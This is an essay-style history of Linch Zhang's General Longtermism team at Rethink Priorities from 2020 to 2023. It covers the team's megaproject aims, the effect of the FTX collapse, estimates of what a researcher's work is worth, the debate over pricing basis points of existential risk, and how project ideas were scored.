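# Linch Zhang's Longtermist Research at Rethink Priorities, 2020 to 2023

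## Zhang's role and the team's purpose

Linchuan (Linch) Zhang is a researcher and grantmaker who joined Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research organization, in October 2020. In January 2022 he took charge of its new General Longtermism team, which looked for large projects that could lower the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and for people to run them. He gave up managing the team in 2023 and went back to research.

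The work grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members give to global health charities or campaign for farmed animals. Others are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, chiefly because many more people could live in the future than are alive today. The Global Priorities Institute at the University of Oxford worked with a stronger version, which holds roughly that the most cost-effective opportunities to do good lie in influencing the very far future, thousands or even millions of years away. Someone who accepts only the weaker view can still think that a malaria net is the best use of their next ten dollars, but on the stronger view that is probably a mistake.

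Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of the future's value, such as a collapse from which civilization never recovers. Longtermists give it much of their attention because its damage would last, while most attempts to shape the year 3000 will fade long before then. People who aren't longtermists also have reason to worry about it, since the same catastrophe would kill people who are alive now.

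### Rethink Priorities and its longtermism department

Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford founded Rethink Priorities in 2018. Its mission was to "help funders make better grants and help organizations do higher impact work" (Rethink Priorities, 2020). It advises a fairly small group of organizations. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation with close ties to effective altruism, was its main client in 2022. Rethink Priorities has also advised the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and animal welfare groups such as The Humane League.

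Animal welfare dominated Rethink Priorities' early years, and longtermism caught up with it only in 2022. The figures below come from the organization's own annual reviews (Rethink Priorities; Rethink Priorities, 2021; Rethink Priorities, 2022).

| Year | Staff | Spending | Working time on animal welfare | Working time on longtermism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16 | about $833,000 | 72% | 8% |
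| 2021 | 28 | about $2.1 million | 61% | 23% |
| 2022 | 58 | about $7.5 million | 36% | 36% |

The longtermist work restarted in 2020 with three hires and little money. In a public Q&A that December, Rethink Priorities said it expected to enter 2021 with about $121,000 reserved for longtermism and hoped to raise at least $403,000 more. A staff member who had forecast the year's fundraising thought longtermism was more likely than the other areas to miss its target because the team was new, had published little and did not yet have a well-vetted research plan.

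A year later, the plan was still only partly formed. For 2022, Rethink Priorities intended to build a team for AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should control advanced artificial intelligence. That team would work largely on behalf of Open Philanthropy. The rest of the department might continue working on nuclear risk and forecasting, or explore something new.

This led to the two teams of 2022. The AI Governance and Strategy team had a defined subject from the start. The General Longtermism team, under Zhang, covered anything else that might matter to the long-run future, and had more freedom than other teams to do work other than research. The department grew from three people at the start of 2022 to 19 by November, counting assistants, temporary fellows and contractors.

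### Zhang before 2022

Rethink Priorities hired Zhang to improve its ability to forecast both the near and the distant future. He had worked as a programmer at Google and at the food company Impossible Foods, and had led several local effective altruism groups. During the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, he worked with University of Oxford researchers and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction, to forecast its course. When Rethink Priorities announced the appointment, it described him as one of the 100 best forecasters on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, and one of the 20 best on questions about the pandemic.

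Few public sources describe what Zhang studied at the time. In December 2020 Rethink Priorities listed his topics as forecasting and longtermist research. The next month Zhang posted a short investigation of how to set priorities in anti-aging work, which he had written as a work trial for the organization. By November 2021, when Rethink Priorities again invited questions from the public, his topics were forecasting and AI governance and strategy. The staff list then included only one other researcher under longtermism, Michael Aird. The department spent part of 2021 trying to find out how accurate forecasts are on the questions effective altruists care about, but its annual review did not specify what each staff member contributed.

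Zhang had a forecaster's training and about fifteen months at the organization when he became a manager. Two researchers, Renan Araujo and Ben Snodin, joined the team in February 2022, along with a research fellow who left in May. Four more people joined in August and September.

Zhang also worked as a grantmaker that year, outside his job at Rethink Priorities. From January 2022 he was a guest manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and awards grants to longtermist projects. He was also a "regranter" for the FTX Future Fund, one of a group of people who could recommend grants on its behalf. In a review of the team's first year, which Rethink Priorities published in December 2022, Zhang wrote that the research helped him judge grants and that grant applications raised questions for the research.

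### What the team set out to do

Longtermist donors in 2021 appeared to have more money than they could spend well. Effective altruists called this a "funding overhang", and Rethink Priorities hoped to reduce it by finding projects that could use a great deal of money and still meet a high bar for cost-effectiveness. A year later, Rethink Priorities said that some of the most promising areas had no adequate places to put the money. If that was right, another report advising donors which charity to choose would achieve little, and someone needed to come up with new charities.

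The General Longtermism team's first declared aim follows directly from this. In its form for people interested in joining, the team said it existed primarily to help create "longtermist megaprojects" faster and better than would otherwise happen. It defined these as projects with a decent chance of reducing existential risk at a scale of hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which is around a hundred times Rethink Priorities' total spending in 2021.

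The team's second aim was to work out which "intermediate goals" would improve the long-run future. Nobody can work on the long-run future directly, so longtermists pursue nearer goals that they expect to help, such as a treaty on a class of weapons or stricter safety rules for laboratories. It is often unclear which of these goals would help and which would be useless or even harmful.

The team planned to imagine what longtermists might want to exist in five to twenty years, then reason backward to steps that someone could take now, such as making a grant, doing a further study or founding a small organization that might grow into a megaproject. The first aim was therefore a little less ambitious than it sounds, since a project could start small as long as it had room to grow.

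### What it did instead

In the December 2022 review for Rethink Priorities, Zhang conceded that neither aim described the year accurately. The primary focus had actually been "somewhat scalable entrepreneurial longtermist projects", and the secondary focus had been to pursue projects and research questions that seemed especially valuable as opportunities arose.

One reason to trust this account is that Zhang was writing for possible employees, funders and collaborators, and people don't readily admit to such readers that they missed a stated purpose. But the money for megaprojects had largely gone by December 2022, so it was convenient to have lost interest in them already. The timing of the team's other work gives the account some support. Snodin spent most of April to September 2022 on a new career-advice service for professionals, and Araujo's main project ran a ten-day workshop for 13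 Brazilian students that summer. Both began well before the money disappeared, and both were far smaller than a megaproject.

Zhang's explanation is that small projects that looked cost-effective were much easier to find than large ones, and that team members' preferences played a part. The team had also heard criticism of the word "megaproject". Snodin (2023), setting out the team's next strategy, later wrote likewise that most of the ideas the team liked best "were not really 'mega'", although some could have grown a great deal.

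The team had started from the premise that good uses for very large sums were scarce because nobody had looked hard enough. Its handful of members searched for most of a year and found mainly uses for small sums. That result gives the premise no support, although a search by so few people over so short a time cannot show that good uses for very large sums do not exist.

The second aim also faded, though less visibly. The public results that came closest to it that year were Snodin's work on strategy for advanced nanotechnology, which he had begun at a previous employer, and a first breakdown of the important questions in nuclear strategy, which Zhang and a colleague sent to a funder. Neither is a general account of which goals longtermists should pursue.

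### The collapse of FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's best-known donors. In November 2022 its customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, FTX could not pay them, and within days it filed for bankruptcy. Much of the customers' money had gone to Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from this fortune, had become a major source of longtermist grants within months of opening in early 2022. It stopped at once. Technology shares had also been falling all year, and other large donors, including Open Philanthropy's, held much of their wealth in them. Zhang guessed that the two events together had cut the money available to effective altruism to about a quarter of its level at the start of the year, but he had not evaluated the figure rigorously.

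Rethink Priorities had healthy reserves and was in no immediate danger, but it said that some of its most promising new projects would have to wait for new funders. Zhang's team had enough money from other sources to last until the end of 2023. The 10 people and groups he had recommended for 16 FTX grants were worse off. After the bankruptcy, neither he nor they could be sure of the grants' moral or legal standing. He wrote that he felt "rather sorry" about the trouble this had caused them and that he had tried to reach all of them.

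The team's first aim was to find ways to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The collapse removed the reason for that aim, because the money was no longer available.

### After 2022

The team spent the winter deciding what to do next. In December, Zhang saw two leading options, which were to keep working on new longtermist projects or to merge into the AI Governance and Strategy team. After about three months, every member still preferred the first. The strategy that Rethink Priorities (2023) published in May allocated 65% of the team's time to helping founders start projects and 25% to high-level strategic questions, and reserved the rest for unforeseen opportunities. The team also renamed itself the Existential Security team.

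Snodin now led the team, and Zhang stayed on as a researcher with a separate agenda on strategic questions. When a reader asked about the change, Zhang replied below Snodin's strategy post that he had never really wanted to be a manager. He had taken the role because he thought effective altruism was short of managers and believed the new team could carry out important projects. He still believed both things, but did not consider himself an unusually good fit for management.

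The May strategy lasted about a month. In June the team dropped its strategic research and its reserve of flexible time, and limited its project work for the year to risks from AI. Zhang's agenda did not change, so he was the only member still working on anything like the original second aim.

By December the team was changing course again. Looking back on the period since April, Snodin reported that it was running one AI advocacy project itself and was about to launch another project with outside founders. But it would no longer look for outside founders by default, partly because funding was even scarcer than expected. Snodin was also stepping back, though he said this had not caused the shift.

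The team's name stayed in use for a while after the plan ended. Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities General Support 2024* (2024) still includes Existential Security among the research programs that a $2.1 million grant was to support. By late 2025, Rethink Priorities' budget no longer had a line for existential security or longtermism, and its website now lists none of the people who worked on Zhang's team in 2022 as staff.

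The other half of the department, the AI Governance and Strategy team, fared better. It became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works to reduce risks from the most advanced AI systems, according to Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. Open Philanthropy was funding IAPS under that name by January 2024 and recommended a further $828,049 that April, according to Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support April 2024* (2024). When Davis became sole chief executive of Rethink Priorities in July 2024, the organization announced that Wildeford would concentrate on AI and continue advising IAPS. Rethink Priorities was the institute's fiscal sponsor, providing its legal and administrative home, and in late 2025 was preparing for IAPS to leave.

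Rethink Priorities has since begun to build a new AI Strategy team. Its president, Kieran Greig, advertised in *kierangreig's quick takes* for someone to lead it. He described the team's work as reducing existential risks from AI, which is close to the focus that Zhang's old team had narrowed to in June 2023.

Zhang had left by then. Forethought's *Linch Zhang* describes him as a former Rethink Priorities researcher who is now a visiting scholar at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. He is also a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, where he started as a guest the same month he took over the team.

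## What a research organization adds

Rethink Priorities uses some of effective altruism's money to study how to spend the rest. This is worthwhile only if the advice improves other people's spending by more than the research costs. In October 2021, Zhang tried to estimate that improvement.

When Zhang advertised longtermist research jobs at Rethink Priorities (2021), a reader asked in the comments how much more good they would do there than by continuing to work independently or with the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a group of about two people. Zhang replied that the reader should probably just apply, but he also gave an estimate, which he called very loose and subjective.

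### The estimate

Under its theory of change, Rethink Priorities would improve the world mainly by influencing other people's decisions. A researcher would study a question, a grantmaker would change a grant in response, and the money would do more good. Zhang therefore guessed, in dollars, how much the projects that advised funders had improved those funders' decisions.

Zhang's estimates for one researcher's work over one year ran from the middle six figures to the high seven figures, or very roughly from $500,000 to $8 million, with a median of $1–2 million. Each figure in the range is an average under different assumptions, and Zhang warned against reading the range as a 90% interval. He also put the chance that the work did net harm above 5%. Bad advice can move money from a better project to a worse one. Since a 90% interval leaves 5% of the probability below its lower end, one that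 reflected this chance of harm would have to start below zero.

He then adjusted for two things the calculation left out. If Rethink Priorities could have hired someone almost as good, a new researcher adds only the difference between them. But someone who joins early can help the organization grow without losing quality. Zhang thought the second consideration was slightly stronger. He concluded that a junior longtermism researcher should perhaps value a year at Rethink Priorities as much as adding about $2.2 million to effective altruism's funds. That was 26 to 34 times what researchers there earned at the time, which was $65,000 to $85,000 a year.

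### Checking it against total spending

Zhang tested the range against the size of the movement. Six months earlier, Rethink Priorities had about 12 full-time researchers, and effective altruists were spending around $400 million a year. If each researcher improved decisions by $8 million, the organization would deserve credit for about a quarter of that spending, which Zhang found much harder to defend than a share of 1.5%.

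| Value of one researcher-year | Total for 12 researchers | Share of $400 million |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $6 million | 1.5% |
| $1 million | $12 million | 3% |
| $2 million | $24 million | 6% |
| $8 million | $96 million | 24% |

His median therefore implies a share of 3–6%, two to four times the 1.5% he was comfortable with. That doesn't rule out his median, since he offered 1.5% only as an example of a believable number. But Rethink Priorities was growing quickly. By November 2021 it had the equivalent of 19.75 full-time researchers, and at that size the median implies 5–10%, unless the movement's spending had also grown.

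Zhang added that one study may guide several years of grants. He expected two to five years in some cases, such as a colleague's work on European Union laws for farmed animals. At the same rate, the movement would spend $0.8–2 billion over two to five years, and $12–24 million is only 0.6–3% of that. But this lowers the share less than it seems to, because if each year's research guides five years of spending, five years of research will soon guide each year's spending, and the small shares will add up to the original one. Zhang's point matters most for a young organization with little earlier research, as Rethink Priorities was.

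A second check suggested a value toward the top of the range. Michael Aird, Zhang's colleague in longtermism, also worked part-time as a guest manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund, which funds projects that build up the movement. According to Zhang, Aird was roughly indifferent between an extra hour of research and an extra hour of grantmaking. A grantmaker's hour can affect a lot of money, so valuing Aird's research at the same rate gives a high figure. However, Aird thought there was a decent chance that grantmaking would do more direct good in the near term. He preferred research partly because he hoped to manage researchers in the long run, and that preference is weak evidence of what his research was worth to funders.

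Zhang was also applying an average for the whole organization to a junior hire in one of its newer departments. The clearest example Rethink Priorities gave of moving money in 2021 was in animal welfare, its largest area, where its advice on European farmed animal policy had shifted several million dollars. For its work on nuclear risk, it could report only that it had engaged with the relevant organizations and funders.

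The best evidence that the research changed any decisions comes from interviews Rethink Priorities held that autumn with people who used its work or whom it hoped to reach. It judged that it had improved at least one important decision for about half of them, had not yet produced anything relevant for a quarter, and had failed to be useful in the way it had hoped for the remaining quarter. Some interviewees also complained that it spent a lot of time on analysis that didn't matter to any particular decision. These results were provisional and came from an organization assessing itself, but they make it fairly credible that funders listened. They are little help in estimating the size of the effect, because an "important decision" could concern ten thousand dollars or ten million.

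### A dollar guided and a dollar added

Aird objected that readers might think Zhang was equating a dollar guided toward a good project with a dollar added to the movement's funds. The comparison depends on where the guided dollar would otherwise have gone. Suppose a dollar normally does one unit of good. Moving it from a useless project gains one unit, the same as a new dollar would. Moving it from a project that is half as good gains only half a unit, and moving it from a harmful project gains more than one.

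Zhang replied that he didn't think the two were equal either. In the typical case, he said, a funder wants to put a certain sum into an area. Rethink Priorities looks at the evidence and names the best options, advises against the area, or reports that the question needs more research. In the first two cases, Zhang counted the advice as an improvement of perhaps 20–50% on the sum, depending on how good the funder already was. Some colleagues had given figures below 20% for particular reports. Zhang thought Aird's view implied an improvement of more than 100%, which seemed too high.

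This makes the check against total spending harder to pass. If a researcher improves the spending they guide by 20–50%, they have to guide $2–10 million to add $1–2 million of value. Twelve researchers would have to guide $24–120 million a year, or 6–30% of everything the movement spent. An organization that advises Open Philanthropy could conceivably influence that much, but it is far more than the several million dollars in the organization's best example.

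Zhang also raised the problem of double counting. There is usually at least one grantmaker between a donor and the people doing the work. If the researcher and the grantmaker each claim the whole improvement, together they claim twice the good they did. Zhang admitted that he might have been sloppy about this. Aird had not had the point clearly in mind and withdrew even his tentative claims about which kind of dollar was worth more. He still held that the two are not necessarily equal, and Zhang agreed. Aird said he had further reasons from his grantmaking for his original view, but that his opinions were unstable.

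Zhang's percentages allow a comparison between advice and new money if a new dollar would do as much good as the funder's dollar would have done without advice. That was doubtful during the funding overhang of 2021, when an extra dollar might have sat unused for years. In that case, good advice would be worth more in extra dollars than Zhang's method suggests.

He named another weakness that works in the opposite direction. His method depends on the assumption that effective altruists already divide their money among causes in a basically reasonable way, which he did not believe. If a funder supports the wrong cause, a 50% improvement in how it does so may be worth very little.

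As a last check, Zhang said he knew of no employee who had researched a donation opportunity and judged it clearly better than Rethink Priorities. He conceded that self-interest could explain this. People who think their employer is a poor use of money also tend not to stay, so I would give this check little weight.

### The cost of a researcher

Zhang later reported his team's costs in a summary for Rethink Priorities. Between January and November 2022, the team used 54.5 months of full-time research work and spent about $721,000. About $542,000 of this was direct cost, mostly pay, and $179,000 was operations overhead. The total comes to about $159,000 per researcher-year.

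Dividing Zhang's $1–2 million by this figure does not show that the team returned six to thirteen times its cost, because the estimate concerned researchers who advised funders in 2021, and the 2022 team spent much of its time trying to start projects. Zhang's summary listed outputs but did not estimate their value. He wrote that almost any real benefit would come after 2022 and would need substantial further work by the team or others, the cost of which is not included in the $721,000. By then there was also much less money for anyone to help direct.

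The cost is more useful for estimating how much a researcher who does advise funders must achieve. If advice improves a grant by 20–50%, a $159,000 researcher-year pays for itself once it has guided roughly $320,000–800,000, which is little compared with what large foundations give away. Even if Zhang's median were six times too high, the research would still cover its cost, as long as its net effect was positive.

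### Training researchers

Rethink Priorities also trained researchers. In 2021 it received nearly 665 applications for 11 temporary places as fellows and interns. It ran the program to develop talented people and to give its own staff practice in managing. Four of the 11 joined the longtermism team, two of them roughly half-time. Together the four added about three quarters of a researcher-year to a team whose employees expected to provide about 1.9 over the whole year. However, the team did not judge the internship mainly by the research it produced.

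Zhang's job advertisement suggests what a junior researcher could expect. He listed good mentorship, interesting questions, research that could affect decisions, and little bureaucracy as advantages. The drawbacks he listed included having no senior longtermist researchers, which must have limited the mentorship. He also missed seeing colleagues in person, and thought the work gave researchers less freedom than academia did and was less likely to lead to revolutionary discoveries. The lower chance of such discoveries follows from the theory of change, since a funder usually wants help with a choice it already faces.

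A colleague thought the advertisement was too hard on Rethink Priorities. He pointed out that academics also have to write what their field will publish, and that some people at the organization were active in academic publishing. Zhang answered that development economists in earlier hiring rounds had seen the weaker incentive to publish as a real disadvantage. He later took back part of what he had written about freedom. When he had felt uneasy about going straight into AI governance, his managers had fully supported him when he brainstormed and contacted people about "weird ideas" instead.

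Zhang supervised Lizka Vaintrob in the summer of 2021, an experience she described in *Reflection on my time as a Visiting Fellow at Rethink Priorities*. She had just finished a degree in mathematics and comparative literature and was used to writing large papers the night before the deadline. Zhang helped her divide a project into steps, such as three hours of reading or a rough list of ideas to circulate for comment, and they set a date for each. When she fell behind, he helped her find out what was holding her up and change her priorities. By the end of the summer she knew about 25 people in effective altruism whom she could ask for help, up from about ten.

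She also thought she might have had too much freedom. She spent a long time choosing topics, and some of her reading, including a study of the risks from conflict between great powers, led to no finished work. Another fellow, whom Aird managed, found remote work very hard and never fully stopped feeling out of his depth.

Vaintrob warned that her account was one-sided and that the job might have turned her into someone who liked that kind of job. She posted it while Rethink Priorities was hiring, and Zhang knew she was writing it, although nobody pressed her to write it. I find her description of Zhang's supervision convincing because it is specific. The effect of the program as a whole is harder to judge. Several fellows and interns went on to jobs at effective altruist organizations, but Rethink Priorities had chosen about one in 60 applicants, and people that strong might well have found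 such jobs anyway.

### Looking for other people's errors

Fellowships take up experienced researchers' time, and effective altruism had few such researchers. After the 2021 program, some managers advised Rethink Priorities to consider how much supervision they could reasonably provide before taking on a fellow.

In *Red teaming papers as an EA training exercise?*, Zhang (2021) had suggested a form of training that would need less of it. Trainees would try to find every factual and conceptual error in an influential paper or blog post, preferably one by someone effective altruists respected. Possible targets included Rethink Priorities' own reports. The term "red teaming" comes from US military exercises in which a red team played the enemy, according to EA Forum's *Red teaming*.

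Zhang suspected that a bright school leaver could do this exercise, and was more confident about someone with a good science or social science degree. Trainees would understand at least one subject deeply and have something to show employers. They would also learn specific reasons to doubt the movement's accepted views, whereas newcomers often have only a vague sense that those views are odd. Because the exercise needed little guidance, it would reduce the disadvantage of living far from the movement's centers or knowing few of its members. Some of the errors might be large enough to matter, which would make the exercise useful to funders too.

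Zhang also had doubts about the training. The best critiques he knew of, such as a critique of Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, mostly came from people who noticed mistakes while trying to understand a subject. People who set out to find errors may settle for trivial ones or imagine them. He also wondered whether criticism was a less important skill than developing one's own research direction, in which case the training could make people less bold.

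In *Idea*, published seven months later, MaxRa, JasperGo and colleagues (2022) proposed fellowships in red teaming. MaxRa is Max Räuker, who joined Zhang's team that same month. A later edit credited Zhang with having had the idea first, so the authors may have arrived at it independently. Groups of three or four would read about a topic for four to eight weeks, then spend two or three working days attacking a particular argument. One suggested target was a hypothetical report on why effective altruists should work to ban autonomous weapons.

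The proposal lost some of the appeal of Zhang's version. It called for experienced researchers to supervise the fellows and comment on their work, partly because a poorly supervised group might publish dangerous information. One commenter doubted that beginners could do the job, because effective altruists had already argued over most of the suggested topics and discussed some of the less examined ones only in private. Another, Aaron Scher, recommended choosing each target together with a researcher who wanted the criticism and would promise to read it. Otherwise, a team could write a decent critique that never reached the right person. Rethink Priorities had heard a similar complaint from users of its own research.

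Training for Good, which ran courses for effective altruists, took up the fellowship idea within weeks. Its Red Team Challenge began in May 2022 with a short workshop. Teams of two to four people then had four weeks to criticize an idea and publish the result, and Training for Good expected each person to spend about 16 hours. Anjay Friedman, Bryce Woodworth and Chris Lonsberry used the challenge to examine a paper by the philosopher Christian Tarsney on whether anyone can predict the far future well enough for longtermism to work, and they continued until July. Their choice of paper is some evidence against the worry that trainees would criticize only trivial things, but one team that overran its schedule isn't enough to show whether the format works for most people.

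### Zhang as a manager

A shortage of managers helped persuade Zhang to lead a team. The argument for managing is similar to the one for training, since a manager also contributes mostly through other people's work. Zhang's team averaged about five full-time researchers, including him. If managing had taken all of his time, he would have had to raise the output of the other four by about a quarter to replace his own research.

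In his comment on Snodin's strategy post, Zhang wrote that he and many others had built a "strong and capable team" in 2022, but that managing had not made him happy. Although he doubted his fit for the job, Vaintrob's account suggests he was good at supervising one junior researcher. Leading a team also meant setting its strategy and raising its funding. A shortage of managers is a reason for someone with moderate aptitude to try the job, but a weaker reason to stay in it when a colleague can take over, as Snodin did.

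## How projects were chosen

In November 2021, shortly before he took charge of the General Longtermism team, Zhang asked other effective altruists how many dollars the movement should spend to reduce existential risk by one basis point, or a hundredth of a percentage point. Such a reduction would turn a 10% risk into a 9.99% risk. He counted a catastrophe as existential if it would permanently cut the value of the future to less than half of what it could have been.

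### The price of a basis point

Zhang also gave his own answer, which he called "very fragile". He assumed that the money came from a funder like Open Philanthropy, with cash available and aims close to the movement's.

| Cost of removing one basis point | Zhang's view in November 2021 |
|---|---|
| about $100 million | Fund it, if the estimate is robust |
| about $300 million | Lean towards funding it if it is urgent; otherwise study it more first |
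| about $1 billion | Lean weakly against funding it now, but pay for research and seed funding |
| far above $10 billion | Decline, with exceptions for very large or very clear plans |

He was willing to explore projects costing $1 billion because the movement might have more money later, and because governments or outside billionaires might pay for an idea supported by a simple argument.

A price like this can rule out whole subjects. The philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from asteroids this century at about one in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point. At $100 million per basis point, removing all of it is worth $1 million. If every realistic asteroid project costs far more, longtermists should work on something else. He put the risk from climate change at one in a thousand, or ten basis points, so removing it is worth $1 billion.

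Zhang said he would still back a $100,000 project that removed a tenth of the asteroid risk, which exactly matches the price he set for reducing risk, but only if someone outside the movement could run it with little supervision and its downside risk was negligible. For a project that small, the time people spend finding and checking it is a large part of the total cost.

When a reader asked where the numbers came from, Zhang said he had worked backward from one project that people had recently begun to think worth funding, then adjusted for his own optimism and for how much money the movement might have. He declined to name the project. A friend of his had divided the movement's money by the remaining existential risk, applied a discount, and got slightly smaller numbers. Dividing $50 billion, a figure another reader used, by Ord's estimate of a one-in-six total risk this century gives an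 average of $30 million per basis point. The next project is usually worse than the average one, so reducing risk by another basis point should cost more than that.

Other people's answers varied widely. One respondent's gut estimate was about $1 billion, because the movement had plenty of money but few projects that could grow without becoming much less effective. Zhang was confused by a figure from Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which worked out at $20 billion, 200 times his own. A reader explained that it came from a deliberately conservative case, research to speed up the response to new pathogens. Open Philanthropy used it as a floor and expected work on AI risk to do better.

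Reductions in extinction risk can also be valued by counting only people alive now. If the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, and one basis point less extinction risk saves 700,000 of 7 billion people on average, the reduction is worth $3.5 billion. This overstates the value of some projects, such as helping survivors rebuild after a catastrophe, which save far fewer people who are alive now. Including future generations raises the value, and one respondent's formulas gave results from $70 billion to $100 trillion, depending mainly on how steeply they discounted the future.

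Much of this spread comes from confusing what a basis point is worth with what a funder should pay for it. Someone might value a basis point at $3.5 billion, but they would be foolish to pay that much when they could buy one for $100 million. A funder with a limited budget buys the cheapest reductions first and stops when the money runs out. Zhang wanted to estimate the price of the last purchase, so his answer depended on how much money was available and which projects existed.

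### A threshold without projects

Other people soon used Zhang's numbers for a different purpose. One writer took a range of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point and calculated that preventing existential risk saves a living person for $125 to $1,250, which would make it far cheaper than bed nets. Joshua TM, who co-led a biosecurity grantmaking program, objected that Zhang had proposed a funding threshold, not estimated what any project achieves. Proposing that charity evaluators recommend only charities that save a life for $500 doesn't show that any such charities exist. He suspected that the threshold was based on real estimates and wanted to see them.

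The range came from *.01% Fund* (2022), in which Zhang proposed a fund for projects that could reduce the risk by at least one basis point if all went well. It would make seed grants of $30,000 to $10 million and leave larger funders to pay for growth. A commenter asked him to list some existing longtermist projects and estimate how much each reduced the risk. Zhang replied that he had no such model for any existing project. He said that most work so far had gone into building the movement and setting priorities, and that in AI it was hard to be confident even about whether a project raised or lowered the risk. He offered to make rough calculations for future engineering projects instead.

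That reply largely supports Joshua TM's objection. The problem Zhang himself expected was that applicants would produce bad models and the fund might end up with projects that "collectively save like 10 Earths". He thought later funders could correct for this, and that people who argue in words exaggerate just as much without anyone noticing. The second point is fair, but numbers are also easier to copy than arguments.

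A reader also pointed out a flaw in the unit, which is that the same work counts for less when other risks are higher. Suppose a project removes a 1% risk from pandemics. If there are no other risks, it gains 100 basis points. If there is also a 99% risk from AI, the chance of surviving both rises only from 0.99% to 1%, a gain of one basis point. With other risks at Ord's one in six, the measured gain falls by only about a sixth, so the flaw matters mainly to people who are very pessimistic about another risk.

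In September 2022 Zhang added a warning to both posts that the numbers were off-the-cuff and not at all robust. He worried that people would repeat them because others had. He now saw more reasons to think reducing risk was expensive than cheap. He didn't tell readers to ignore the numbers, since others had independently arrived at similar ones. He had no real plans to start the fund.

In 2023, Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations Team found that a project must reduce existential risk by more than 1.5 basis points per billion dollars to be ten times as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets. That means it must cost less than about $670 million per basis point. This threshold compares existential risk work with bed nets for someone who is neutral about risk and counts only the people of the next 120 to 180 years. It is not a direct check on Zhang's figure,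 because it doesn't measure what longtermists should pay or what any project achieves.

The same report's comparison of twelve imaginary projects is more useful. Zhang's $100 million price requires a project to remove ten basis points per billion dollars. Of the nine projects the report rated at least possible, the best removed 7.2 on average. The other three removed 55 or more, but the report labeled them implausible. One basis point per billion, the level at which Zhang would pay only for research and seed funding, was well within the plausible range. These are one researcher's judgments about invented cases, but if they are roughly right, very little would have qualified for a grant that Zhang felt comfortable recommending outright.

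### What counts as a megaproject

Benjamin Todd, then head of 80,000 Hours, called for very large projects in *Effective altruism needs more 'megaprojects'* (2021). Most of the movement's projects could use up to about $10 million a year, and he wanted some that could use $100 million. He argued that three of these would do more good than ten medium-sized projects, even if they were a third less cost-effective. At two-thirds of the effectiveness, $300 million does as much good as $200 million spent on medium-sized projects, and ten of those would use about $100 million. The three large projects would therefore do about twice as much good for three times the money, which is worthwhile only if the extra $200 million had no better use.

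EA Forum's *Megaprojects* also sets the threshold at $100 million a year. Zhang's team spoke of hundreds of millions. All these definitions are based on the resources a project uses, and Michael Aird's *Why and how to be excited about megaprojects* (2022) warned against valuing resource use for its own sake. A small project that achieved the same result would be better, because it would leave money and people free for other work. Aird still wanted people to look for large projects, since a movement used to having little money had probably overlooked them.

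A commenter on Aird's post gave an example with invented numbers. A movement has $2 billion, and whatever it doesn't spend on special projects buys one unit of good per $2,000. Project Alpha produces 1,000 units for $100,000, and project Beta produces 200,000 units for $100 million, so Alpha is five times as cost-effective. The movement buys both and then pays researchers $200,000 to find one more project like either of them. Another Alpha brings the total good produced to about 1.15 million units, while another Beta brings it to 1.30 million. The commenter's total for Beta was higher because the commenter left out the cost of buying the second one. With only $1 million to spend, the movement could not buy Beta.

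Critics also disliked the word "megaproject" because researchers already used it for dams, power stations and other enormous building works, usually those costing at least $1 billion. Some definitions start lower, and *Megaprojects redefined* cites one of 100 million euros. The Project Management Institute's *Megaprojects* gives an estimate that nine out of ten go over budget, often by more than 50% after inflation, so to someone who knows this research, calling an idea a megaproject sounds like a reason not to fund it.

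Defenders replied that a research institute or a grant program is nothing like a bridge. The better distinction is whether a project can start small. A charity meant to grow to $100 million a year can stop at $1 million if it isn't working, whereas half a dam is useless. Most of the ideas effective altruists discussed could grow in stages, and Zhang's team intended to start small anyway. The objection applied more to underground refuges, one of the ideas Zhang liked best, because much of their cost would be construction.

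### From three hundred ideas to thirteen studies

The team collected a few hundred ideas from existing lists, conversations with experts and its own discussions. It then removed duplicates and ideas that were vague, clearly weak or unable to grow, which left slightly more than 100. (The "lesser-known" megaproject ideas that Zhang posted in April 2023, supposedly rejects from this database, are a joke. One is a really big malaria net.)

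Next, the team scored each idea on five weighted factors: impact at scale, feasibility, downside risk, cost, and whether the team was well placed to help. Zhang started this work, Max Räuker and Renan Araujo continued it, and Araujo finished it with Marie Davidsen Buhl, a research assistant who joined in August 2022. Buhl and Araujo did most of the scoring, and they worked quickly. According to Rethink Priorities, the team then grouped the ideas by their average rank and by how much the scorers disagreed.

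The table below illustrates such a model with invented projects, scores and weights. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher is always better, so a cheap project scores high on cost and a safe one scores high on downside risk. The "scale" weights are 50% for impact, 20% for tractability and 10% for each of the other criteria. The "thrift" weights move 20 percentage points from impact to cost.

| Invented project | Impact | Tractability | Downside risk | Team fit | Cost | Total, scale weights | Total, thrift weights |
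|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask stockpile | 9 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| Mentoring scheme | 5 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Lobbying campaign | 8 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |

The stockpile comes first with the scale weights and last with the thrift weights, even though the evidence about masks is the same. Suppose the campaign's 8 for impact is the average of one scorer's 10 and another's 6, and the two agree about everything else. With the scale weights, the campaign's total is 7.3 from the first scorer, which puts it at the top, and 5.3 from the second, which puts it at the bottom, but the average doesn't show this. A few hours of research on the campaign could therefore be worth more than the same time spent on the mentoring scheme, and the team did pick some ideas for further study because the scorers disagreed about them.

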